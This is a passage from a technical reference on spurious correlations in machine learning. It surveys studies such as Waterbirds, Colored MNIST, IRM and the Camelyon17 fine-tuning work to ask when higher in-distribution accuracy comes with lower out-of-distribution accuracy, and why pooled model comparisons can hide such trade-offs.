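Among the three ERM networks, higher ID accuracy goes with higher worst-group accuracy, and the differences are large. The network trained for one epoch gets 7.1% of the worst training group right, so it has barely begun to learn the unusual photographs. The network trained to convergence gets all of the unusual training photographs right, and 60% of the worst test group. Among the group DRO networks, higher ID accuracy mostly goes with lower worst-group accuracy. A developer who picked from all seven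 networks by ID accuracy would take group DRO trained to convergence, whose worst-group accuracy is 13.6 points below the best in the table.

Sagawa and colleagues also ran a wider search on Waterbirds, trying several penalty strengths and numbers of epochs for each method and keeping the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation split. ERM reached 97.0% ID accuracy and 63.7% worst-group accuracy. Upweighting, which samples every group equally often in training, reached 95.1% and 88.0%, and group DRO reached 93.5% and 91.4%. Compared with ERM, group DRO had 3.5 points lower ID accuracy but almost 28 points higher worst-group accuracy. Within ERM, the search raised worst-group accuracy by only 3.7 points over ordinary training. This suggests that selecting models by ID validation accuracy on Waterbirds lowers worst-group accuracy mostly by favouring the wrong training method,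 and much less by favouring the wrong ERM model.

Teney and colleagues also found a trade-off within training runs. They compared five methods: ERM, class balancing, mixup (which trains on blends of two examples), a selective form of mixup that restricts which examples may be blended, and an adjustment of the outputs after training for a change in class frequencies. They tested these on Waterbirds in two setups, one fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and the other freezing the pretrained network and training only a linear classifier on its features. In each setup, they ran every method with ten random seeds, plotted ID and OOD performance at every epoch, and marked the epochs with the best ID and best OOD scores in each run. In both plots, OOD performance tends to fall as ID performance rises. They report a clear trade-off both between epochs of the same run and between methods,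 and conclude that ID validation is a poor guide for choosing an epoch or a method.

This experiment covers more seeds and epochs than the one by Sagawa and colleagues. However, Teney and colleagues show the pattern only in scatter plots and don't quantify its strength. They also don't say which photographs they used for the ID score, which matters because the standard validation split is balanced. Two of their five methods act on class frequencies rather than backgrounds, so some of the spread between methods may come from the shortage of waterbirds.

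In the ERM rows from Sagawa and colleagues, ID and worst-group accuracy were both much higher after 300 epochs than after one. This can still be consistent with a falling pattern across epochs if worst-group accuracy rises early in training and declines later, since two points from one schedule can't rule out a peak between them. The results can also both hold if worst-group accuracy depends on the learning rate and other settings.

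### Colored MNIST

In Waterbirds, the background is useful because some birds are hard to recognize. Colored MNIST makes the core feature unreliable by adding wrong labels, so the best possible accuracies can be worked out exactly. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built it from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in these steps:

1. Give each image the label 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
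2. Flip the label with probability 25%.
3. Colour the image red or green so that the colour agrees with the flipped label a fixed share of the time. That share is 80% in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

An environment is a set of data from one source, with its own strength of spurious correlation. A classifier that reads every digit perfectly and ignores colour is 75% accurate in all three environments. A classifier that uses only colour averages 85% accuracy in the training environments and gets 10% in the test environment. The condition for a reversal therefore holds, and the mixing formula gives a slope of (0.10 − 0.75)/(0.85 − 0.75) = −6.5.

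The label noise is essential to this design. Without it, a good network would classify the ID digits almost perfectly without using colour. With noise below 15%, the digit would predict the training label better than the colour does, and ID accuracy would correctly rank the digit-only classifier above the colour-only one.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each method. The table's rows for ERM, IRM and grey images give their measurements, and the other rows give values implied by how the data was built.

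| Classifier | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Colour only | 85% | 10% |
| Digit only | 75% | 75% |
| Opposite of the colour | 15% | 90% |

The best possible ID accuracy is 85%, which a classifier can reach using colour alone, because colour is more likely to be right when the digit and the colour indicate different labels. ERM's 87.4% is above this limit, so it cannot be accuracy on new images. The network must have memorized some of the random labels in its training set. On new ID images it would score at most 85%, but still beat the digit-only classifier.

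The best possible OOD accuracy is 90%, from a classifier that predicts the opposite of what the colour suggests. No classifier could learn to do this from the training environments, where colour predicts the label well. For a developer who doesn't know the direction of the shift, the realistic target is 75%, the accuracy of a perfect digit reader in every environment. The network trained on grey images comes within 2 points of that, while ERM on coloured images does much worse than guessing.

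Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains on data from several environments to find a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. In practice, it adds a penalty to the average loss. The penalty grows when making all the model's outputs more confident, or all of them less confident, would lower the loss in any one environment.

IRM penalises a colour-based classifier because colour's reliability varies between the training environments. The classifier should be 90% confident in one environment and 80% confident in the other, so no single level of confidence is right for both. A digit-based classifier should be 75% confident in both, so IRM does not penalise it. IRM therefore needs at least two environments in which the spurious feature has different strengths, and a record of which environment each example came from.

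IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's in the training environments and 49.8 points higher in the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's penalty weight, among other settings, by a random search of 50 trials. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the search arrived at a weight of about 91,000. Ranking the trials by ID accuracy would have favoured a weight near zero, which makes IRM nearly the same as ERM.

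Later results on IRM are mixed. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), ERM and IRM both had a test error of about 75% on a variant of Colored MNIST with 5,000 training images. With 60,000 images, IRM's error fell to 32.8%, while ERM's was still 72.0%. On another variant, where a hidden variable affects both the colour and the label, ERM's error was 65.2% with 1,000 images and 67.6% with 60,000. More data from the same environments did not stop ERM from using the colour, but IRM needed many images to reduce its reliance on it.

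Other tests found no advantage for IRM over ERM. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used a different set of coloured digits and divided the training data into environments in two ways. IRM did not beat ERM with either, although a greyscale baseline worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple problem with two-bit inputs where the practical version of IRM finds a worse predictor than ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had also worked on the original IRM paper, compared nine methods on seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) and found that carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best of them. These results do not change what Colored MNIST shows about ID accuracy, because the network trained on grey images provides the same comparison without IRM.

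### Planted words in text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on text. They used three datasets: Amazon book reviews, which the classifier labels helpful or unhelpful; news articles in four categories; and film descriptions, labelled thriller or romance. They gave each dataset a spurious feature, or shortcut, in three ways, making nine combinations.

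- In the label-generated version, a word tied to the label, such as "moon" or "sun", appears before common words like "the" and "of". It agrees with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Grunenwald and colleagues also flipped 20% of the labels.
- In the confounding version, a hidden variable influences both the label and the planted feature, which reflects the hidden variable accurately in 99% of the cases in one environment and 90% in the other.
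- In the selection version, they planted nothing and dropped examples until a chosen feature agreed with the label in 70% or 90% of those that remained.

The planted or selected relation is completely reversed in the OOD test data. ERM and IRM trained the same linear classifier on the frozen outputs of DistilBERT, a small language model, so any difference between them comes from the training objective.

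ERM was more accurate than IRM on held-out ID data in all nine combinations, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. After the inversion, IRM was more accurate in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. IRM's largest lead was on film descriptions with planted words, where ERM scored 81.2% on ID data and 14.7% after the inversion, and IRM scored 79.0% and 72.8%. A developer choosing between them by ID accuracy would have picked ERM. The size of the ID gap did not reliably predict the size of the loss. On news articles with confounding, ERM led by 11.7 points on ID data and trailed by 45.5 after the inversion.

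Label noise affected OOD accuracy as the condition for a reversal predicts. On news articles with planted words, raising the noise from 0 to 25% lowered ERM's OOD accuracy from 80.7% to 30.9%, because the text became less reliable and the planted word relatively more useful. IRM's rose from 73.3% to 80.5% at the penalty weight used in the main experiments. With no noise, ERM was more accurate than IRM even after the inversion.

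The study's evidence on IRM has two limitations. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight by OOD accuracy, which a developer without shifted data could not do. Their table for that choice is also inconsistent with their main result on confounding. In all twelve of its confounding entries, ERM has higher OOD accuracy than every version of IRM, although they write in the accompanying text that IRM consistently does better. The results for planted words and selection are more reliable.

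They also tested a naturally occurring spurious feature, the association between gender and profession in online biographies. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the typical gender of the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, and inverted the relation at test time. Over ten pairs of professions, mean OOD accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. ERM did worse on similar professions, averaging 28.3% on the five closest pairs and 58.4% on the five most distant. Gender adds more information when the rest of the biography distinguishes the two professions less clearly.

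### Whether built reversals are too extreme to matter

One objection to these tests is that no ordinary change of hospital or camera turns a feature that is right 85% of the time into one that is right 10% of the time. Teney and colleagues themselves say that complete swaps of background between classes may be rare. The outcome on Colored MNIST also depends on colour being correlated with the label in the same direction in both training environments. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), adding a training environment in which colour agreed with the label less strongly, but in the same direction, left a large performance gap between the worst and the typical environment. Adding one in which the relation was reversed closed most of the gap.

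The objection is right about the size of the losses, since ERM's 70-point drop on Colored MNIST is no reason to expect one that large in deployment. It is weaker against the reversal itself, because accuracy under milder shifts can also be calculated for a built dataset. If only the mix of matched and mismatched images changes, a classifier's accuracy on each kind stays the same, so its overall accuracy changes linearly with the share of matched images. On Colored MNIST, taking 85% as ERM's ID accuracy, the lines for ERM and IRM cross where colour agrees with the label roughly 70% of the time. At any lower share, including the 50% at which colour is useless, IRM would be ahead. Waterbirds needs no such calculation, because the background already matches the bird in half of its test images.

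The strength of the spurious feature in training matters as much as the size of its shift. Grunenwald and colleagues tested a weak one by inserting the names of two actors into film reviews at a rate of 5%, with one name usually in positive reviews and the other in negative ones. ERM was more accurate than IRM on ID data (75.5% to 73.3%) and on the OOD data as a whole (73.9% to 70.4%). But as on Waterbirds, the ranking reversed in the worst case, with ERM scoring 57.4% and IRM 67.1% on reviews that carried the misleading name.

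Experiments on built datasets can therefore show that ordinary training of ordinary networks produces the reversal, how strong the spurious feature must be for it to start, and which OOD metric detects it. These datasets are also a fair test of any rule for picking models without OOD data, because the right choice is known in advance. They can't show how often such features occur in real data, because someone chose the background, colour or word and deliberately made it stronger than the core feature. Grunenwald and colleagues call their planted words controlled proxies for real shortcuts, which are more diffuse and much harder to isolate.

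## Why training favours the spurious feature

When the background predicts the training labels better than the bird does, using it lowers the average loss, so ERM uses it. But trained networks also rely on backgrounds in many real photographs where the animal's shape is enough to determine the label. How to interpret an ID score depends on what causes this reliance. Under some causes, the classifier with the highest ID accuracy is not the one with the highest OOD accuracy, so better training on ID data moves the model away from the best OOD classifier. Under others, the same classifier is best on both distributions, and the cause only affects how far from it training ends up.

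### A noisy core feature creates a trade-off

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) uses two features that, like the label, each take the value +1 or −1. The core feature Z matches the label with probability (1 + γ)/2, both before and after the distribution shift. The spurious feature S matches the label with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and ρ can change. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w_Z·Z + w_S·S. If both weights are positive, its prediction always matches the feature with the larger weight.

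Suppose Z is always right (γ = 1). For a classifier that uses only Z, the slope of the training loss with respect to w_S is −ρσ(−w_Z), where σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0 and 1. The slope is negative whenever ρ is positive, so training adds weight to S although Z already classifies everything correctly. The extra weight makes the classifier more confident on the examples where S is right, which are the majority. Li proves that under a ridge penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss, w_S is positive but always smaller than w_Z. The classifier therefore makes no errors however ρ changes, so weight on a spurious feature does not by itself cause errors.

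If the core feature Z is sometimes wrong, the trained classifier follows the spurious feature S on every example once ρ in training exceeds γ. As in the mixing example, the classifier does worse than Z if S is less accurate than Z after the shift. Li simulated a core feature that is right 77.5% of the time and a spurious feature that is right 90% of the time in training. Classifiers trained on the same data failed when the spurious feature's accuracy fell to 35%, but beat the core feature when the spurious feature's accuracy fell only to 85%.

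### Reliance when the core feature is enough

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied "easy-to-learn" tasks without the noise. The core feature determines the label and has the same distribution in training and testing. In training, the spurious feature takes two values and is independent of the core feature within each class. These tasks involve no trade-off, yet linear classifiers still use the spurious feature because of two properties of the training data that Nagarajan and colleagues call skews.

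**Geometric skew** affects the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weight norm (the length of the weight vector) of all classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Under some conditions, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this classifier if training continues indefinitely. Nagarajan and colleagues illustrate the skew with a two-dimensional dataset, and the bird example can illustrate it with invented numbers. The core score x is larger for a bird that is easier to see.

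| Photograph | Core score x | Background z | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint waterbird over water | 0.25 | +1 | +1 |
| Faint landbird over land | −0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| Clear waterbird over land | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Clear landbird over water | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A classifier that uses only x needs a weight of 4 for the faint birds to reach a score of 1. With weights of 1.6 on x and 0.6 on z, every photograph scores exactly 1 on the correct side, and the norm is only 1.71. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background. It misclassifies a faint waterbird over land, giving it a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

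The mismatched photographs in the table are all clear because there are few of them. If one bird in ten is faint, a set of ten mismatched photographs has no faint bird about a third of the time, while several hundred matched photographs almost certainly contain some. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the norm that a max-margin classifier needs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that it grows with the number of images. They suspect that larger samples contain harder examples, but they take the growth as given. A classifier that uses only core features therefore needs a much smaller norm to fit the small mismatched group than to fit the whole training set. If q is the first norm divided by the second, the weight on the spurious feature lies between 1 − 2√q and 1/q − 1. At q = 0.01 it is at least 0.8. As the spurious correlation weakens, the groups become equal in size, q approaches 1 and the weight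 must approach 0.

**Statistical skew** is the imbalance between the numbers of matched and mismatched examples. To isolate it, Nagarajan and colleagues use four points, x = ±1 and z = ±1, where x always equals the label and z equals the label with probability p. The max-margin classifier ignores z at any p below 1. Gradient descent stopped after a finite time still uses z, because every example has about the same loss in the first steps, so the weight on z grows in proportion to 2p − 1.

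For this dataset the whole course of training has an exact solution if the loss is exponential, the steps are very small and both weights start at zero. With t for training time (the learning rate times the number of steps),

w_z = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w_x = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

The weight on the spurious feature never shrinks, and it rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 for p = 0.95. The weight on the core feature keeps growing, but only as fast as the logarithm of t.

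| Training time t | Weight on z | Weight on x | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1.43 | 3.83 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 6.08 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.47 | 12.99 | 0.11 |

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio falls as 1/ln t in every easy-to-learn task whose training set has no geometric skew, and that it falls more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger. A ratio below 1 causes no errors on these four points, but at a ratio of 0.37, a background 2.7 times as strong as in training would outweigh the bird.

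Nagarajan and colleagues also tested the statistical skew in networks. They made two copies of a set of images, added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other, and repeated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Repeating images changes the counts but not the geometry. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the unbalanced set lost more accuracy when the spurious feature changed than networks trained on the balanced one. For linear classifiers on easy-to-learn tasks, they also show that reliance on the spurious feature disappears when both skews are absent.

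Neither skew creates a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Suppose one bird in ten is faint and 95% of backgrounds match in the ID data. The classifier from the table, which errs only on faint birds over the wrong background, then misclassifies 0.5% of the ID photographs. Its error rises to 5% if half the backgrounds match and 9.5% if only 5% do. A classifier that uses the bird alone makes no errors, so ID accuracy ranks the two correctly, but they differ on only 5 ID photographs in a thousand. Most ID test sets could hardly separate them, and a plot of OOD against ID accuracy for such models would show a nearly vertical line.

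However, a network trained on a few thousand photographs will not recognize every bird. The bird determines the label but is a noisy feature for that network, so relying on the background can raise ID accuracy. Limited data can therefore create a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy in an otherwise easy task.

### Limited data and the strength of regularization

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses such a case for linear regression. The target depends on the core features plus noise, and the spurious features are only correlated with the core ones. With unlimited data, the best model gives the spurious features no weight. The paper measures reliance on them by replacing the core part of an input with an unrelated one, such as swapping a boat for a truck but keeping the boat's background, and taking the covariance between the model's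 output and the original label.

Without regularization, and with more examples than features, this reliance averages zero. A ridge penalty usually lowers the ID loss by stopping the model from fitting noise in a limited sample. But it also tends to spread weight over correlated features, which moves some weight to the background. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when the core features are uncorrelated with one another and the sample is large enough relative to the number of features, reliance is positive and still increasing with the penalty at the value that minimizes ID loss.

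Here limited, noisy data create the trade-off, and the strength of the penalty determines where a model falls on it. ID validation selects a penalty that leaves the model relying somewhat on the spurious features. The ID loss is almost flat near that penalty, so a slightly weaker penalty would reduce this reliance while barely raising the ID loss. It is less certain that the OOD loss would also fall, since Bombari and Mondelli derive only a lower bound on the OOD loss from the amount of reliance.

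Bombari and Mondelli show that a very wide network with a random, fixed first layer behaves like ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when the developer adds no penalty. The size of this built-in penalty depends on the activation function (the non-linear function inside the network). In their simulation without explicit regularization, a network with a tanh activation relied on the spurious features, while one with a nearly linear activation hardly did.

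### Label noise that a model memorizes

In Colored MNIST, wrong labels made the digit less reliable than the colour, and the colour also predicted the labels of new ID images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a different effect of wrong labels. A model that reaches zero training error has to memorize them, and it does so using nuisance features, which are unrelated to the task. These features don't improve ID accuracy, but they make the model vulnerable to distribution shift.

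Their theorem concerns a linear classifier and a shift that changes only the nuisance features. It has three conditions:

- Every nuisance feature that the classifier uses has a weight of size between τ and M.
- The average shift pushes against the nuisance weights, by at least γ per feature when the average gives larger weights more influence.
- No example that the classifier labels positive has a score above τγk, where k is the number of nuisance features in use.

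Under these conditions, the shift turns each positive answer negative with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²),

C is the highest score of any example and σ measures the random variation of the shift.

For example, suppose a classifier gives 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.05 each. On ID data these features vary independently around zero, with variance 0.1, so their contributions mostly cancel and change a score by about 0.16 (one standard deviation). If a shift lowers every feature by 0.25, every score falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25, and a score of 1 becomes negative. With ten such features, scores would fall by only 0.125. Many small weights can therefore cause many errors after a shift while barely affecting ID accuracy.

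Sanyal and colleagues simulated this with one core feature and 299 nuisance features, and flipped 20% of the training labels. Larger training sets raised ID accuracy with or without the flipped labels. With flipped labels, they also lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier used more nuisance features to memorize the additional wrong labels. Across training sets of different sizes, OOD accuracy therefore fell as ID accuracy rose, whereas the two usually rise together.

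That falling line appears because a larger training set improves the classifier's use of the core feature but also gives it more noise to memorize, so ID accuracy rises while OOD accuracy falls. This is not a trade-off, because removing the nuisance weights would not lower ID accuracy, whereas ignoring a background that predicts the label would. In the same simulation, stronger regularization raised both accuracies.

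Sanyal and colleagues chose the shift in the simulation separately for each trained classifier, so that it opposed the sign of every nuisance weight. This is close to the adversarial case that Miller and colleagues excluded from their model. If the 100 shifts of 0.25 had random signs, they would typically move a score by 0.125, not 1.25. Sanyal and colleagues also varied the direction and found the inverse correlation when the shift was within 45 degrees of the worst direction. The correlation became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees.

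In their image experiments, they did not choose the shift this way. They trained small networks of different widths to zero training error on a version of Colored MNIST. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when label noise was low and moved in opposite directions when it was high. They also fine-tuned about 400 networks on satellite photographs from five classes. Before training, they paired classes with world regions in 90% of the training images and added label noise with probability 0.5. The OOD images came from later dates.

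| Satellite models | ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label noise, memorized | inverse correlation |
| No label noise, zero training error | positive correlation |
| Label noise, not fully memorized | positive but weaker correlation |
| Label noise, no pairing of class and region | almost no correlation |

Some of the models that did not fully memorize the noise had stopped training early. The noise rate is extreme, so the experiment is better evidence that memorization can reverse a trend than that it commonly does. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations without label noise are not enough to produce an inverse correlation. That holds for the models they trained, but Teney and colleagues found that out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose on Waterbirds, without adding label noise.

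### Learning rate and other training choices

Ordinary training settings also affect how much a model relies on spurious features. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, on tasks where the core feature determines the label. All the networks in the table except the transformer trained at a constant learning rate until they classified every training image correctly.

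| Task | Network | Lowest OOD accuracy | Highest OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Two digits side by side, the brighter one spurious | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Celebrity faces (worst group) | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Larger learning rates generally gave higher OOD accuracy, up to the point where training became unstable. The proposed explanation is that a network mostly follows the spurious feature early in training, and large steps quickly make its outputs more extreme, so it becomes confidently wrong on the mismatched examples. For example, if a network follows the background with equal confidence on 95 matched and 5 mismatched photographs, the mismatched ones account for 18% of the cross-entropy loss when the scores of the two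 classes differ by 1, and 92% when they differ by 4. The few mismatched examples then dominate the updates, as if the developer had given them more weight. Across runs, the peak share of the loss that came from such examples during training correlated strongly with OOD accuracy.

In the four-point problem, by contrast, a learning rate ten times larger only has the same effect as ten times as many steps, which reduces the ratio of the weights at t = 100 from 0.37 to 0.24. The slow decay in the linear case therefore cannot fully explain the large differences in the table, which must have a further cause, such as the change in which examples drive the updates.

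The learning rate changes how much of the spurious feature a network keeps. It does not create a trade-off here, since the core feature is sufficient. The study reports balanced or worst-group accuracy without plotting it against ID accuracy, so its results on these tasks don't show whether the gains came with lower ID accuracy. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, however, large learning rates raised ordinary test accuracy and reduced reliance on backgrounds, which suggests that choosing a learning rate by ID validation would sometimes lead to a large one anyway.

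Regularization does not consistently increase or reduce reliance on spurious features. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained small transformers that all did well on ID data but learned different rules. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 18 of 30 one-layer models learned a rule with about 55% OOD accuracy. With weight decay, all the one-layer models learned another rule. In Bombari and Mondelli's regression, by contrast, a moderate penalty increased reliance on spurious features. The effect of optimizers that rescale the gradient differently in different directions also varies. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) found that whether rescaling increases or reduces reliance depends on whether the spurious feature lies in directions where the inputs vary a lot or a little, so a setting that worked on one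 dataset may do harm on another.

Some choices can also raise OOD performance without changing the ID score. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) models a predictor as a structured part, which behaves similarly on both distributions, plus a part that can exploit shortcuts. Under suitable regularization, ID performance depends mainly on how well the shortcut part fits the training data, while OOD performance depends mainly on how well the structured part fits it. Longer reasoning during training can then improve the structured part without improving ID validation performance.

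Changing the training data can raise out-of-distribution accuracy while lowering in-distribution (ID) accuracy. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with increasing shares of examples that contained misleading correlations. Accuracy rose on unseen types of misleading correlation and fell on ordinary examples. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) studied models that learn which of two responses people prefer. Adding examples in which neither response is better lowered ID accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2% and raised accuracy from 71.0% to 81.1% on data where the spurious features carry no information. Choosing training data by ID validation accuracy would therefore exclude these examples.

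## Choosing which models to compare

Settings such as the learning rate, the weight penalty and the mix of training examples change how much a model relies on the background, so varying them produces models with many degrees of reliance. If a researcher fixes these settings, the models differ mainly in other ways and may show the opposite trend between ID and OOD accuracy on the same data.

### A study of 31,000 networks that found no trade-off

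Four of the five patterns at the start of this reference come from Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took nine image architectures pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on 36 datasets. The datasets fall into ten tasks. Datasets within a task share labels but come from different sources, such as photographs, sketches and clip art of the same objects. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned each network on one dataset, then measured its ID accuracy on held-out images from that dataset and its OOD accuracy on the other datasets in the task. This gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD data.

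For every architecture and dataset, they tried two learning rates, two training lengths (10 and 100 epochs) and three kinds of image augmentation. They also trained either the whole network or only its last layer, using either all the training data or only 10 or 100 examples per class. Their scatter plots leave out the small training sets and the networks where they trained only the last layer, so each plot has at most 9 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 points, 12 per architecture.

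The pattern depended mostly on the task. For example, ID and OOD accuracy rose together on household objects, while the points formed a vertical line on images of car interiors. OOD accuracy did not systematically fall as ID accuracy rose in any of the plots, and Wenzel and colleagues report that they "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness". They advise practitioners who want better OOD accuracy to concentrate on ID accuracy. They acknowledge that trade-offs may exist but suspect that they are uncommon on test sets that were not chosen adversarially. The rank correlation between ID and OOD error, averaged over the tasks, was 0.49, so ID accuracy was only a moderate guide to OOD accuracy even without a trade-off.

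Several design choices narrowed the range of models. In a preliminary search on three datasets, Wenzel and colleagues tried four learning rates and four training lengths, from 3 to 1,000 epochs. For each architecture, they then kept the two-by-two grid that contained the best setting. This suits a study of good models but excludes many weaker ones. They also trained each configuration only once, because repeating it with other random seeds would have taken too much computing time. They advise readers of the scatter plots to look at the densest regions, since the networks outside them usually had poor settings and had not converged. If there is a trade-off, some of the models with the best OOD accuracy will be among those outliers.

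In their results on Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset, ID accuracy varied little. With settings chosen by ID validation, the nine architectures averaged between 95.9% and 97.8% on ID data and between 78.6% and 86.3% on OOD data. Across these nine pairs of averages, R is about 0.87. This figure is rough because the standard errors are large (up to 4.5 points for OOD accuracy), but if anything, architectures with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy.

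### Retraining the last layer on Camelyon17

Teney and colleagues ran their main experiment on the same dataset but varied random seeds and training length instead of architecture. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took ten copies of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, which the makers of the dataset had pretrained with ten different random seeds.
2. They froze every layer except the last, so that each network turned an image x into a fixed list of features h = f(x).
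3. They trained a new last layer, which is a linear classifier on h, from random starting weights with ERM. They did this with ten seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models.
4. They repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 classifiers at a time and penalizes them for using the same features. This gives another 24,000 models.

The method in step 4 minimizes

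L = L_classification + λ × L_diversity,

where L_classification is the usual cross-entropy loss and

L_diversity = Σ_x Σ_{i<j} ∇_h g_i(h) · ∇_h g_j(h).

The sums run over all training images x and all 276 pairs of classifiers. The gradient ∇_h g_i(h) describes how the largest output of classifier i would change if each feature in h changed slightly. The dot product of two gradients is large when both classifiers respond to the same features in the same way.

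In a linear classifier, this gradient is the vector of weights for the predicted class. Suppose there are only two features, and two classifiers predict the same class. If both have weights (1, 1), they contribute 2 to the penalty. If one has weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), they contribute nothing, although both may classify the training images well. The penalty therefore pushes some classifiers towards features that ordinary training would leave nearly unused. Because the products can be negative, the penalty is also lower for classifiers whose weights oppose each other, and some of these will be poor on any data. Teney and colleagues chose 24 classifiers and λ = 10 because they gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

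They plotted the results separately for each of the ten pretrained networks. Among the ERM models of one network, the retraining seed made little difference. The number of epochs made more, and in nearly every network OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. The classifiers trained with the diversity penalty covered a much wider range of ID accuracy, and the falling trend was obvious among them. At the low end of that range, OOD accuracy often rose with ID accuracy before it began to fall. In some networks the pattern was hard to see, because the classifiers still left large parts of the plot empty.

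The networks had similar ID accuracies, but the plots of OOD accuracy run from 45% to 70% for two of them and from 65% to 90% for another.

Teney and colleagues then replotted only the ERM models trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks in one plot. The 100 points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found on Camelyon17, with no sign of a falling trend. Fixing the epoch had removed the variable that produced most of the trend within a network, and pooling the networks had added differences in OOD accuracy unrelated to that trend.

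This replotting proves that a vertical line is compatible with a hidden trade-off. It doesn't prove that the networks of Wenzel and colleagues contained one, since the two studies trained different models.

### Why pooling hides a trade-off

As the mixing model showed earlier, the trend across a population depends on whether its models differ more in how well they recognize birds or in how much they rely on the background. The same formulas show how large the differences in recognition must be to hide a trade-off. Let c, the accuracy from the bird alone (a model's core skill), now vary between models around an average of 80%. Let w again be the reliance on the background, which is right 95% of the time on ID data and 5% after the shift. When w is small and c stays near 80%, the accuracies are approximately

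ID = c + 0.15w

OOD = c − 0.75w.

The approximation drops the product of w and the model's departure from 80%, which is small when both are.

If c and w vary independently across the population, the covariance of the two accuracies is

Cov(ID, OOD) = Var(c) − 0.15 × 0.75 × Var(w) = Var(c) − 0.1125 Var(w).

Suppose w has a standard deviation of 0.10, as it would if spread evenly between 0 and about 0.35. Then Var(w) is 0.01, and the covariance is positive whenever Var(c) exceeds 0.001125, meaning that c has a standard deviation above about 3.4 points of accuracy.

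| Standard deviation of core skill | R between ID and OOD accuracy | OOD points per ID point on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −5.0 |
| 1 point | −0.75 | −3.2 |
| 2 points | −0.37 | −1.2 |
| 3.4 points | about 0 | about 0 |
| 5 points | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 10 points | 0.70 | 0.9 |

In every row, R is −1 among models with equal core skill, and each point of ID accuracy gained from the background lowers OOD accuracy by 5 points. But a developer who saw only the pooled plot for the 5-point row would expect each extra point of ID accuracy to raise OOD accuracy by half a point. That is correct on average for models drawn from this population, but badly wrong for a change that increases reliance on the background without changing core skill, as a few more epochs of training can do on some tasks.

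When the shift is milder, smaller differences in core skill can hide the negative correlation. If the background predicts the correct label half the time after the shift, the coefficient falls from 0.75 to 0.30, and a standard deviation of 2.1 points in core skill is enough to make the pooled correlation positive. Many architecture comparisons have a wider spread in core skill than that.

Core skill and reliance on the background may be correlated, which adds the term −0.60 Cov(c, w) to the covariance. If the more skilled models rely less on the background, this term is positive and hides the trade-off further. If they rely on it more, the term is negative and the trade-off is easier to see.

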